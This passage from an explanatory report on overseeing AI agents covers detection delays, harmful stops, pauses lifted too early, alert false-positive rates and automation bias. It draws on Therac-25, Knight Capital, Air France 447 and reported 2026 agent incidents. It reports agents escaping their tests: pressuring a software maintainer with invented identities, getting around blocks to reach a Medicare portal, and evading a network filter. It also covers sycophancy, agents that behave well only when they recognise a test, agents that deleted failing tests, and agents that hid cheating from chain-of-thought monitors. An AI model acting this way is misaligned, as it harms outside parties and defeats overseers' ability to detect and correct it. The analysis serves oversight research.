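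A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, responded much faster to a similar problem in a cybersecurity evaluation with open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer.

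On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

That hour covers attention, decision and execution together. Detection took up to three days, so it accounts for nearly all the delay. AISI attributes this to its general-purpose monitoring, which detected the traffic only afterwards. It says monitoring designed for the evaluation and run during it could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now introducing such monitoring.

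AISI took an hour and OpenAI took five and a half, but AISI's staff had an easier case. Their alert came on a Tuesday morning and pointed to a machine running a known evaluation. OpenAI's alert came early on a Sunday and concerned unusual use of internal accounts, which responders first had to trace to an evaluation.

Overseers watching live would have had time to stop the agent, because it had to persuade someone to accept its code. The software project's maintainer protected it by refusing the change before AISI knew that anything was wrong. The change could not take effect without the maintainer's approval, but AISI had not planned this as a safeguard. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but says that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

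### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It obtained non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records. Nobody stopped the agent, and its run had already ended by the time anyone at OpenAI knew about the access.

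Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from documents presented to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of past agent runs and had recorded the incident by 12 August, so detection took up to 55 days. The team notified the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September.

Information Age places the breach between about four and five in the morning, Australian time, so an overseer with the 60-minute latency of the worked example would probably have been too late to stop the agent. However, Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agent ran into repeated blocks before it found a way around them. An alert on the first few refusals would have come before the harm, making the detection time negative and giving the overseer extra time to act. Someone watching the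 run live might have used that time, but someone reviewing the logs weekly could not have.

OpenAI's 29-day delay before the warning matters for a different control loop, in which Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, decides whether to close it. The agency could not stop OpenAI's agent, but once its staff knew about the weakness, they could close the portal to any other agent or intruder that found it. OpenAI's email reached a public inbox at 2:42 on the morning of 10 September, and staff read it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They then needed four more days, including a weekend, to confirm the weakness and take the portal offline.

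OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The wish to be accurate is understandable, but it kept the portal open longer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

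### Why missed stops go unrecorded

Stopping an agent that could safely have continued is easy to notice because it leaves a half-finished job and often an annoyed user. A failure to stop an agent when necessary is harder to notice, since the run may finish and look like any other in the log. If nobody thought of stopping the agent, staff also have no reason to file a report.

OpenAI found the Medicare case when the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to review old runs. Without that review, the access of 18 June might still be unknown, since Australian agencies had not noticed it. The government's inquiry is examining why they missed it, among other things, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Both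 may find more cases, so reports of missed stops could increase because agents are behaving worse or only because more people are looking.

Missed shutdowns also distort measurements of how quickly overseers act. Suppose a company stops ten harmful runs, on average 20 minutes after the first harmful action, and never notices an eleventh. Its recorded average will be 20 minutes, because the eleventh run has no stopping time to include.

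Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors look at "alert-to-intervention latency" and how much of the agents' activity the monitoring covers. Latency helps auditors find slow approvals, but it excludes the time before the alert. It would include only 30 of the 60 minutes in the worked example and at most an hour of AISI's three days. The Medicare run would have no latency to measure, because no alert led anyone to intervene. To find such cases, auditors would have to read a sample of the runs that raised no alarm and work out when, if ever, someone should have stopped them.

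## Corrections that do harm and pauses lifted too early

An overseer who acts in time can still do harm. The command may interrupt a job at a bad moment, cut off something that other people rely on, or change the wrong thing. A pause that works can also lead to harm if someone lifts it before the original fault is fixed.

### Stops at a bad moment

Suppose a coding agent at a software company is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, 100 at a time. Each batch takes 20 seconds. The agent deletes the old copies, spends two seconds converting the data, and then writes the new copies. If an engineer shuts the agent down during those two seconds, the company loses 100 records, because they exist only in its working memory.

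A stop at a random moment has a one-in-ten chance of falling in that gap. An automatic stop triggered by a deletion would fall in it far more often, because the same deletion opens the gap.

If the agent writes the new copies before it deletes the old ones, a stop leaves duplicates at worst. Many databases also offer transactions, which are groups of changes that the database either completes or undoes as a whole. Neither remedy works for actions outside the database, such as an email to a customer or a bank transfer. For those, the company might add a gentler stop that lets the agent finish its current step. That takes longer and relies on the agent's cooperation, so it suits an agent that is working normally but not one that is corrupting every batch.

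The harm may also come days later. Suppose the agent renews the security certificates that let browsers trust customers' websites, and the safety team suspends it on a Friday. Nothing seems wrong until Sunday, when certificates expire and browsers start warning visitors away. If the team had a list of the agent's routine duties and when each is next due, they could see how long the suspension can last before a person has to take over.

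A stop is unneeded if the run would have finished safely without it, even if the only consequence is a restart. A stop that loses a batch may still have been necessary.

### Knight Capital removes the wrong code

In 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, tried to correct a software fault and spread it instead. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

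Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July it installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. All eight servers still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched this function on, a yes-or-no marker on each order. The function was supposed to stop sending small orders once they had filled the original one, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter it depended on and did not retest the function.

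On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending small orders without end. Staff looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and flagged orders then switched on the old function there too. If the servers shared the orders evenly, this correction raised the proportion of flagged orders that went wrong from one in eight to all of them.

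In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares, and Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC does not state when Knight removed the code, so readers cannot tell from its order how much of the loss this correction caused.

The SEC does not report why the staff chose this fix either. Undoing the latest change is a common and often good response to a software fault, but here the fault lay on the one server that had not received the change. An analyst could write the unsafe control action as "Knight's staff remove the new code while flagged orders are arriving and the old function is still on the servers".

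Disconnecting the router from the market would have been safer. It would have interrupted a service that carried roughly 1% of all trading in listed US shares, but it would have stopped the faulty orders without anyone needing to find the cause first. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, although one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

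The same reasoning applies to an engineer who corrects an AI agent while it is running. If the engineer has misread the fault, the mistaken correction affects live systems at once. If the agent is paused first, the correction has no effect until someone resumes the agent, so the engineer has time to test it on a copy. When pausing the agent would cause harm within minutes, the engineer may have to accept the risk of correcting it live.

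A correction can also be too narrow. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly generated prices from test data. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send faulty orders. In 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges over the later accident. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to the markets.

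### How unneeded stops slow the next one

Unneeded stops can also delay the response to later alarms. Suppose the company's engineers end 50 runs in a month and a review finds that 48 would have finished safely. Managers then require a second opinion before each stop, which takes ten minutes. An agent that acts every 20 seconds will take 30 more actions in that time during the next harmful run. Even without a new rule, an engineer who has seen 48 harmless cases is likely to look for an innocent explanation before stopping a run.

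The engineer's expectation is reasonable, since only 4% of the stops were needed. The hesitation may still be a mistake, because a missed stop can waste more work than an unneeded one. Suppose an unneeded stop wastes one hour of work and a missed stop wastes 100. Letting the agent continue then loses four hours on average (4% of 100), while stopping it loses slightly less than one (96% of one). With these figures, the engineer should stop the agent every time, even though 24 out of 25 stops will be unneeded.

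If a company only tells its engineers to order fewer unneeded stops, they will therefore miss more of the needed ones. The company can instead make each stop less disruptive, for example by saving the agent's progress so that a wrongly stopped run loses only minutes of work. It also has to find out which stops were unneeded, which is difficult because no one sees how a stopped run would have ended. Engineers can replay the run in an isolated copy of the system, though the agent may act differently the second time.

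### The Therac-25's proceed key

Real evidence on this effect comes from the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). The machine stopped itself, and a person had to restart it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) recounts how it gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987.

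When the machine detected a fault, it either suspended the treatment, which required a complete reset, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could resume treatment by pressing "P", up to five times before the machine required a reset. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, some of the messages that came with these stops consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain.

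Most of the malfunctions did not affect patients' safety. A radiation therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 apparent underdoses on some days. Spending five minutes on each would have taken more than three hours. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the stops. She had also understood from her training that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible.

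At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July 1985, the machine paused after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P" to resume, which was standard procedure, and the same thing happened. After the fifth pause the machine suspended itself. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

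That November, Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL to make the machine suspend treatment whenever it detected a fault in the dose rate, so that operators could no longer restart it with one key. AECL reduced the permitted number of restarts from five to three.

This change did not protect a patient in Tyler, Texas, because his operator pressed the key only once. On 21 March 1986 she typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, quickly corrected it to "e" for electron, and started the beam. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P". The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when a second shock hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video link was unplugged and the audio link was broken. He died of the overdose five months later. According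 to Leveson and Turner, an AECL technician later testified that the message meant the dose was either too high or too low.

The pause was correct, and the unsafe control action was the command to resume. The operator had a display that showed too little radiation, a message nobody had explained to her, and long experience of harmless faults. These accounts rest on the testimony of a few staff, so they illustrate how people get used to stops but do not measure the effect. They also concern people who restart a machine, while an overseer often has to decide whether to stop one. The closest match in AI oversight is an engineer who has already approved 40 harmless requests that day when an agent halts to ask for approval again.

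An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error but had separate protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students were using it, and then the machine worked normally for months. The stops had seemed a nuisance since it arrived. After hearing about the Texas accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced them to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings and found the error. Some stops that look unneeded may have a cause that nobody has found yet.

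### Back in service after two weeks

The cancer centre in Tyler took its Therac-25 out of service the day after the overdose. AECL's engineers tested it for a day and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and they suggested an electrical fault. An independent engineering firm ruled that out, and the hospital's physicist found the machine correctly calibrated. The centre resumed treatments on 7 April.

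On 11 April the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, and the machine gave him an overdose that killed him three weeks later. This time the physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could reproduce the message at will. It appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator does. An AECL engineer who tried the next day could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

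The centre resumed too early, in that the fault that had led to the pause was still present and caused the next accident. The staff had searched seriously for the fault, but they resumed because they had found nothing wrong, which is a weaker reason than having found and removed the cause. AECL had also misinformed them. Hager said its staff had told him they knew of no other overdoses, though AECL had investigated the Hamilton accident months before.

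To show that a pause was lifted too early, an investigator needs evidence that the original hazard still existed at that time. A later accident is not enough, because it may have a different cause. Nor is an accident necessary, since the machine would have been just as dangerous if no patient in April had needed a quick correction.

### The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations too early, on 7 July 2026. Its agents could still reach systems outside the test when they attacked Hugging Face four days later.

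The evidence on OpenAI's later pauses is less clear. In one case, the company paused staff's limited access to a model built for long-running tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what changed. The company built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control before partly restoring access.

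The attack on Hugging Face led to broader pauses. In its research clusters, OpenAI halted all runs that let frontier models execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way to execute code, then decided on each remaining project separately. It also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, were still on hold.

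OpenAI also held those runs back because of early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra played no part in the attack. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra*.

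OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026) linked the pause to an agent in a training run that had got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

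| What OpenAI paused | Condition for resuming | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-running model | New tests, better training, monitoring of whole runs, more user control | By 20 July, with limited access |
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Separate clearance for each project | In stages, with many still on hold in August |
| Some frontier training | Isolation, network controls, wider monitoring, stronger alignment training | After two weeks |
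| The largest reinforcement learning runs | Stricter requirements for the training environment | 28 August |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | Still paused in late September |

The agent evaded the filter 23 days after the large run restarted. There is too little evidence to tell whether this was another pause lifted too early, though it may have been, since tighter network controls were among the conditions for resuming. It is not clear from the reports whether the agent belonged to the restarted run, or whether it used a weakness that already existed on 28 August. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, so it may have caught an escape that it would have missed in June. To decide, an investigator would need to know which environment the agent was running in, when OpenAI had cleared that environment, and whether the clearance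 included a test of the filter.

The condition for ending the September pause is also the weakest in the table, because it depends on OpenAI's confidence, which an outsider could not check. An outsider could, in principle, check whether the company had isolated a training environment.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, reports that Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These decisions were voluntary. Anthropic had once committed to pause training of models it could not control, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios.

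Besides creating commercial pressure to end it, a long, broad pause halts research that could make the agents safer. The order in which projects resume therefore matters as well as the date. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to secured environments first.

### What clean runs can prove

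Before it resumes an agent, a company may test it and count the runs without a harmful action. Suppose that each run has the same chance *p* of going wrong and that the runs are independent of one another. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 arises because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The next table applies the bound to a company that runs its agent 1,000 times a day.

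| Clean runs in testing | Upper bound on the failure rate | Harmful runs a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

After 200 clean runs, the company can rule out only failure rates above 1.5%. The true rate may be far lower, but the company would need about 1.1 million clean runs to rule out more than one harmful run a year.

Clean runs are also weak evidence that a repair has worked. If a fault affects one run in 500 and the repair does nothing, engineers will still see 200 clean runs in a row 67% of the time. They would need about 1,500 runs before the chance of a clean record with the fault still present fell to 5%.

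The bound holds only if the runs are independent. If the 200 tests consist of 20 tasks with ten near-identical versions each, and all versions of a task succeed or fail together, the company has only 20 independent results. The bound is then about 15%.

The tests must also resemble real use. The centre in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, so even under ideal assumptions its record could not rule out an overdose rate of one patient in 170. AECL's day of testing was weaker evidence. If its engineers typed too slowly to trigger the fault, they could have repeated the test 3,000 times without seeing it.

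An AI agent may create this problem itself if it can recognise a test. Barrett and colleagues include a loss scenario in which an agent behaves well during evaluation and pursues other goals when it is less likely to be caught. The overseers then believe that testing has confirmed its good behaviour.

Suppose the agent recognises a share *d* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the bound becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *d*)). If it recognises 90% of the tests, 3,000 clean runs rule out only failure rates above 1%, or ten harmful runs a day in the example. If it recognises every test, no number of clean runs can rule out any failure rate in real use. The company usually does not know *d*, so it cannot calculate the bound.

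An agent is less likely to mistake real tasks with restricted permissions for a test, but its behavior on them is evidence only about the conditions in which it performed them. If an agent works for a week without problems while it can read a database but not change it, that shows little about what the agent will do once it can change the database.

### Safeguards relaxed after a quiet period

Companies can also lift restrictions gradually, without anyone giving a command to resume. Barrett and colleagues describe a scenario in which people introduce safeguards, see no accidents for a while and conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary, though the lack of accidents may have been luck. Staff may also have come to see the safeguards as a burden, or new leaders may have other priorities.

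A short period without incidents proves little, as the 3/*n* bound shows, and even a long one tests the agent and its safeguards together. If engineers must approve every deletion and the agent has caused no losses in 3,000 runs, the agent may be safe, or the engineers may have refused 40 bad deletions. The company has to check the refusals before it drops the approval step. Even if there were none, the engineers may have approved every deletion and avoided a loss by luck.

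Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar process for monitoring. Over months, a company removes rules that have never caught a real problem, while exceptions to the agent's permissions accumulate. Each change may be sensible on its own, but all of them reduce the margin of safety and result from the same pressures. A rule meant to detect an event that happens once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of never being triggered in 1,000 runs, even if it works perfectly. Engineers can test such a rule by staging the event.

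Carlucci and colleagues also point out that replacing the model can suddenly change an agent's behaviour while the monitoring stays calibrated to the old model. The earlier clean runs then come from an agent the company no longer uses, so the count of *n* restarts at zero.

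## What the overseer can see

When the Therac-25 operator in Tyler pressed "P" to resume treatment, the display showed that the patient had received too little radiation. Resuming made sense if the display was right. The overseer of an AI agent also acts on what they believe about it, which they infer from logs, alerts and messages. To explain why an overseer didn't stop an agent, an analyst has to work out what the overseer believed at the time.

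### From a signal to a command

STPA originally used the same model for human controllers and computers. France's MIT thesis, *Engineering for Humans* (2017), points out that the method asked analysts to consider what leads people to make errors but gave little guidance on why people behave as they do.

Several researchers at MIT tried to fill this gap. Thornberry (2014), in *Extending the Human Controller Methodology*, added two kinds of cause to the existing three. The first is a person failing to detect feedback or misinterpreting it. The second involves affordances, which are the actions that a design makes possible or suggests. For example, an overseer might press a "clean up" button because it looks like the stop button beside it. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, distinguished between information being available and a person detecting it.

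France and Thomas (2017), in a paper also called *Engineering for Humans*, presented an extension meant to explain why an unsafe action can seem appropriate at the time. It divides a person's process model into beliefs about the state of the process, how it behaves, and its environment. The analyst then asks how the person updates those beliefs and chooses an action.

*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), from an earlier project with General Motors, illustrates these questions. The unsafe control action is that the driver does not brake when the car is parking itself and its computer fails to react to an obstacle. The driver may think the parking system is on when it has switched itself off (state), expect it to brake by itself (behaviour), or see the obstacle without realising that it is in the car's path (environment). If the driver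 is wrong about the state, they may have missed the system switching off, or noticed it without understanding what it meant.

A driver with correct beliefs may still fail to brake because they are waiting for the computer to act, or because they don't know that the brake pedal works while the system is on. Green and colleagues also distinguish a driver who wrongly believes that nobody is behind the car from one who knows that they cannot tell, and who therefore has a reason to check.

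Automating more of the parking did not reduce the number of kinds of mistake the driver could make. Green and colleagues found 42 unsafe control actions for the driver when the computer only steered, and 44 when it also braked, changed gear and watched for obstacles. These figures count kinds of mistake, so they do not show which car would have more accidents.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025) added attention and goals to the model. Engineers can program a computer to use every reading it receives, but people have to choose which readings to attend to. Two people who read the same log may also make different decisions because one is trying to keep a service running and the other is trying to protect its data.

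### Air France 447

France and Thomas demonstrated their extension on how pilots control an aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose, while recovering from a stall. They took their scenarios from Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the first sign of trouble. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. The aircraft then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot at the controls mostly kept the nose up.

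The known facts of the accident suggest how such an action could have seemed right. The crew may have been wrong about the aircraft's state, not knowing that it was stalled. They may also have been wrong about its behaviour, believing that its computers would still prevent a stall. In normal flight, an A330's computers do this even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. The belief would therefore have been true a few minutes earlier, but it became dangerous when the airspeed data failed and the protection was lost.

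The stall warning sounded repeatedly and should have corrected the first belief. According to a passage quoted in Human Factors 101's *Air France Flight 447*, the crew never mentioned the warning or the shaking they had probably felt. Their workload was high, and another alarm was already filling the cockpit with noise. The warning also misled them at one stage, because when the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the readings as invalid and silenced it. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to trigger it.

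Nobody can establish what the pilots believed, so these are only possible explanations. But at least thirteen other crews had lost airspeed data in this way, and four of them had not recognised what was happening, so it is hard to blame the confusion on one weak crew.

### The engineer's picture of the agent

The same questions apply to the on-call engineer at the invented software company. The engineer's unsafe control action is letting an instance run while it deletes customer records.

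| Part of the model | What may have gone wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about state | The engineer thinks the instance can only read the database, but a colleague has restored its right to make changes. | A live list of each instance's permissions |
| Belief about behaviour | The engineer expects the agent to ask before deleting anything, as its previous version did. | A notice of what changed in the new version |
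| Belief about environment | The engineer thinks the instance is working on a test copy of the database. | A clear label on every live database |
| Updating | The engineer sees the message about restored permissions and takes it for routine. | A message that names the consequence: "can now delete customer records" |
| Choice | The engineer knows that records are disappearing, but writes to the agent and waits for a reply. | A rule to end the instance first and ask afterwards |

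Training could help with the choice in the last row, but it would not reveal that a colleague had changed the permissions.

### Feedback that misleads

Missing feedback is hard to notice because an engineer also sees no alerts when all is well. Carlucci and colleagues note that oversight in their combined description of a frontier laboratory excludes some categories of code. If the invented company's monitor skipped configuration files, an agent could expose a database to the internet by editing one, and no alert would appear.

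Delayed feedback, such as an alert half an hour after a deletion, arrives too late to help. Stale feedback is on the screen but is no longer true. A dashboard that last checked an instance at 9:00 might still describe it as "read-only" at 10:00, although a colleague changed the permissions at 9:20. An engineer who is waiting for a report at least knows that it has not come, but one who is reading a stale display has no such clue. Harrington's list of causes to look for includes a controller who is supposed to request fresh information but does not realise that theirs is out of date. Showing the time of the last check next to each value would help.

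Complete and current feedback can still be too much to use. If ten instances each take an action every 20 seconds, an engineer who did nothing but read the log would have two seconds for each action.

An accurate measurement may also measure the wrong thing. Suppose the engineer judges the agent's work by the share of software tests that pass. If the agent deletes the tests that fail, the share rises to 100% while the software stays broken. Carlucci and colleagues find a similar weakness in code review, where reviewers check each change separately and nobody checks their combined effect.

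Another automated system often decides what the overseer sees. Carlucci and colleagues assume an arrangement in which software flags suspicious activity, filters remove some of the flags, and further software summarises the rest before people examine a minority of cases in depth. Suppose the first stage flags 95% of harmful sessions, the filter keeps 90% of those, and the summary preserves the important detail in 90% of the remainder. Reviewers can then recognise only about 77% of harmful sessions, even if they read every summary perfectly. They cannot see what the earlier stages removed, so a filter that is too strict makes the agent look well behaved to them.

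Finally, the agent may write the feedback about itself. Suppose it reports "migration complete, all records verified" when it has not run the verification. It may do this without intending to deceive anyone. If it misunderstood the task, its report will repeat the misunderstanding and so agree with its work. A count of records taken directly from the database would not depend on the agent's understanding of the task. If the agent can also edit its own logs, the engineer needs a copy that the agent cannot access.

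### One real alert in 106

When harm is rare, most of the alerts meant to spare the engineer from reading everything will be false. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alerts would be false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
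|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged session is harmful follows from Bayes' rule:

(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0094

About one alert in 106 comes from a harmful session. The monitor wrongly flags only 1% of harmless sessions, but harmless sessions are so common that these false alerts far outnumber all the harmful sessions.

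At 10,000 sessions a day, the company would get about 101 alerts a day, about one of them real. Investigating each for ten minutes would take nearly 17 hours. An engineer with two hours to spare could investigate 12 alerts properly, with about a 12% chance of reaching the real one, or spend about 70 seconds on each alert.

The engineer might instead stop every flagged session without investigating. If an unneeded stop loses one hour and a missed stop loses 100, as assumed earlier, letting a flagged session continue loses 0.94 hours on average and stopping it loses 0.99. An engineer who ignores every alert therefore does about as well as one who acts on every alert, and neither is unreasonable. If a missed stop lost 1,000 hours, the engineer should stop every flagged session.

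After a missed stop, investigators will find a correct alert that somebody dismissed. To judge that decision fairly, they also need to check whether anything on the screen distinguished that alert from the hundred or so false ones that came with it.

A monitor that caught every harmful session would barely help the engineer, since the share of alerts that are real would rise only to 0.99%. Cutting false alarms from 1% of harmless sessions to 0.1% would raise it to almost 9%. The company could also send flagged sessions to a second monitor with the same error rates. If the two monitors' errors were independent, about 47% of the sessions that both flagged would be harmful, but per million sessions the pair would miss ten harmful ones instead of five. Their errors are unlikely to be independent if both monitors are similar models reading the same log, because both are likely to flag an odd but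 harmless session.

Even the weak alert raises the chance of harm from one in 10,000 to one in 106. That may justify a minor response, such as holding the agent's next deletion for a few minutes, even when it does not justify ending the session. In practice, the company would also have to estimate how common harmful sessions are, and its records leave out those that nobody noticed.

### Good metrics and uneasy testers

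In April 2025, OpenAI had conflicting feedback about an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and trusted the wrong feedback. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released a sycophantic model update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The standard evaluations generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had only the testers' impressions as a reason to hold back the update. It launched the update and later described this decision as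 "the wrong call".

The A/B tests relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the rewards used in training. This weakened the tests, because a model that has learned to please users will tend to get good ratings from them. OpenAI's first explanation, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later suggested, more cautiously, that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

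The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Detection took up to three days, and some users had the faulty version for about five. The prompt change was a weaker correction than the rollback, but it was available a day or two sooner.

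OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to judge whether their unease about this one should have stopped the launch, though in hindsight it looks like a warning that OpenAI should have heeded. If such false alarms were common, the testers' comments had the same weakness as the monitor's alerts, and acting on them every time would have caused many needless delays. Asking testers a more specific question, such as whether the model had agreed with something false or harmful, might have made their comments easier to act on. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers' judgements block a launch even when the metrics look good.

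### Reading the agent's reasoning

Developers have since put more effort into monitoring agents while they work. OpenAI, for example, monitors whole runs, and AISI is introducing live monitoring.

Monitoring an agent can include reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. This feedback can come early enough to prevent harm, because a plan may appear there before the agent carries it out. In experiments OpenAI researchers published in 2025, a monitoring model that read a coding agent's reasoning caught more cheating than one that was given only the agent's actions.

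The same researchers found that developers can easily make this source unreliable. When they penalised an agent during training for reasoning about cheating, it learned to leave its intentions out of the text and kept cheating. The A/B tests of GPT-4o had a similar flaw, because a signal is a poor check on a model trained to look good on it.

Written reasoning can also be incomplete without any such penalty. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose more or less, so a company that relies on reading a model's reasoning needs to repeat such tests with each new model. The test questions were also fairly simple, and a model may have to write out more of its reasoning to carry out a long,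 complicated plan.

An explicit plan to do harm in an agent's reasoning is strong evidence of danger, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose the reasoning reveals a harmful purpose in half of all harmful sessions and never looks suspicious in harmless ones. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, finding nothing suspicious lowers the chance of harm only to about one in 20,000. Real monitors will also raise false alarms, for example when an agent considers deleting a database and decides against it.

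Some overseers never see a model's full reasoning. Companies that buy access to a model often receive only a summary written by another model, and that summary may omit an important sentence.

The agent's reasoning also does not reliably reveal an honest mistake. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy may write that it is removing old test records, and a monitor that looks for bad intentions will find none. A monitor that can also check which database the agent is connected to could catch the contradiction, as could an engineer who sees the number of customer records falling.

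## Automation bias and failing attention

A falling count of customer records can reveal that an agent is deleting them, but only if the engineer looks at the count and believes it over the agent's report that nothing is wrong. People who work with automated systems often do neither. Psychologists studied this in aircraft cockpits long before AI agents existed, and AI companies now have some data on the people who supervise agents.

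### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system does or reports instead of checking it oneself. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system without checking other evidence or despite evidence that contradicts it.

Either error can produce more than one type of unsafe control action. The examples below concern the on-call engineer at the invented software company.

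| What happens | Error | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
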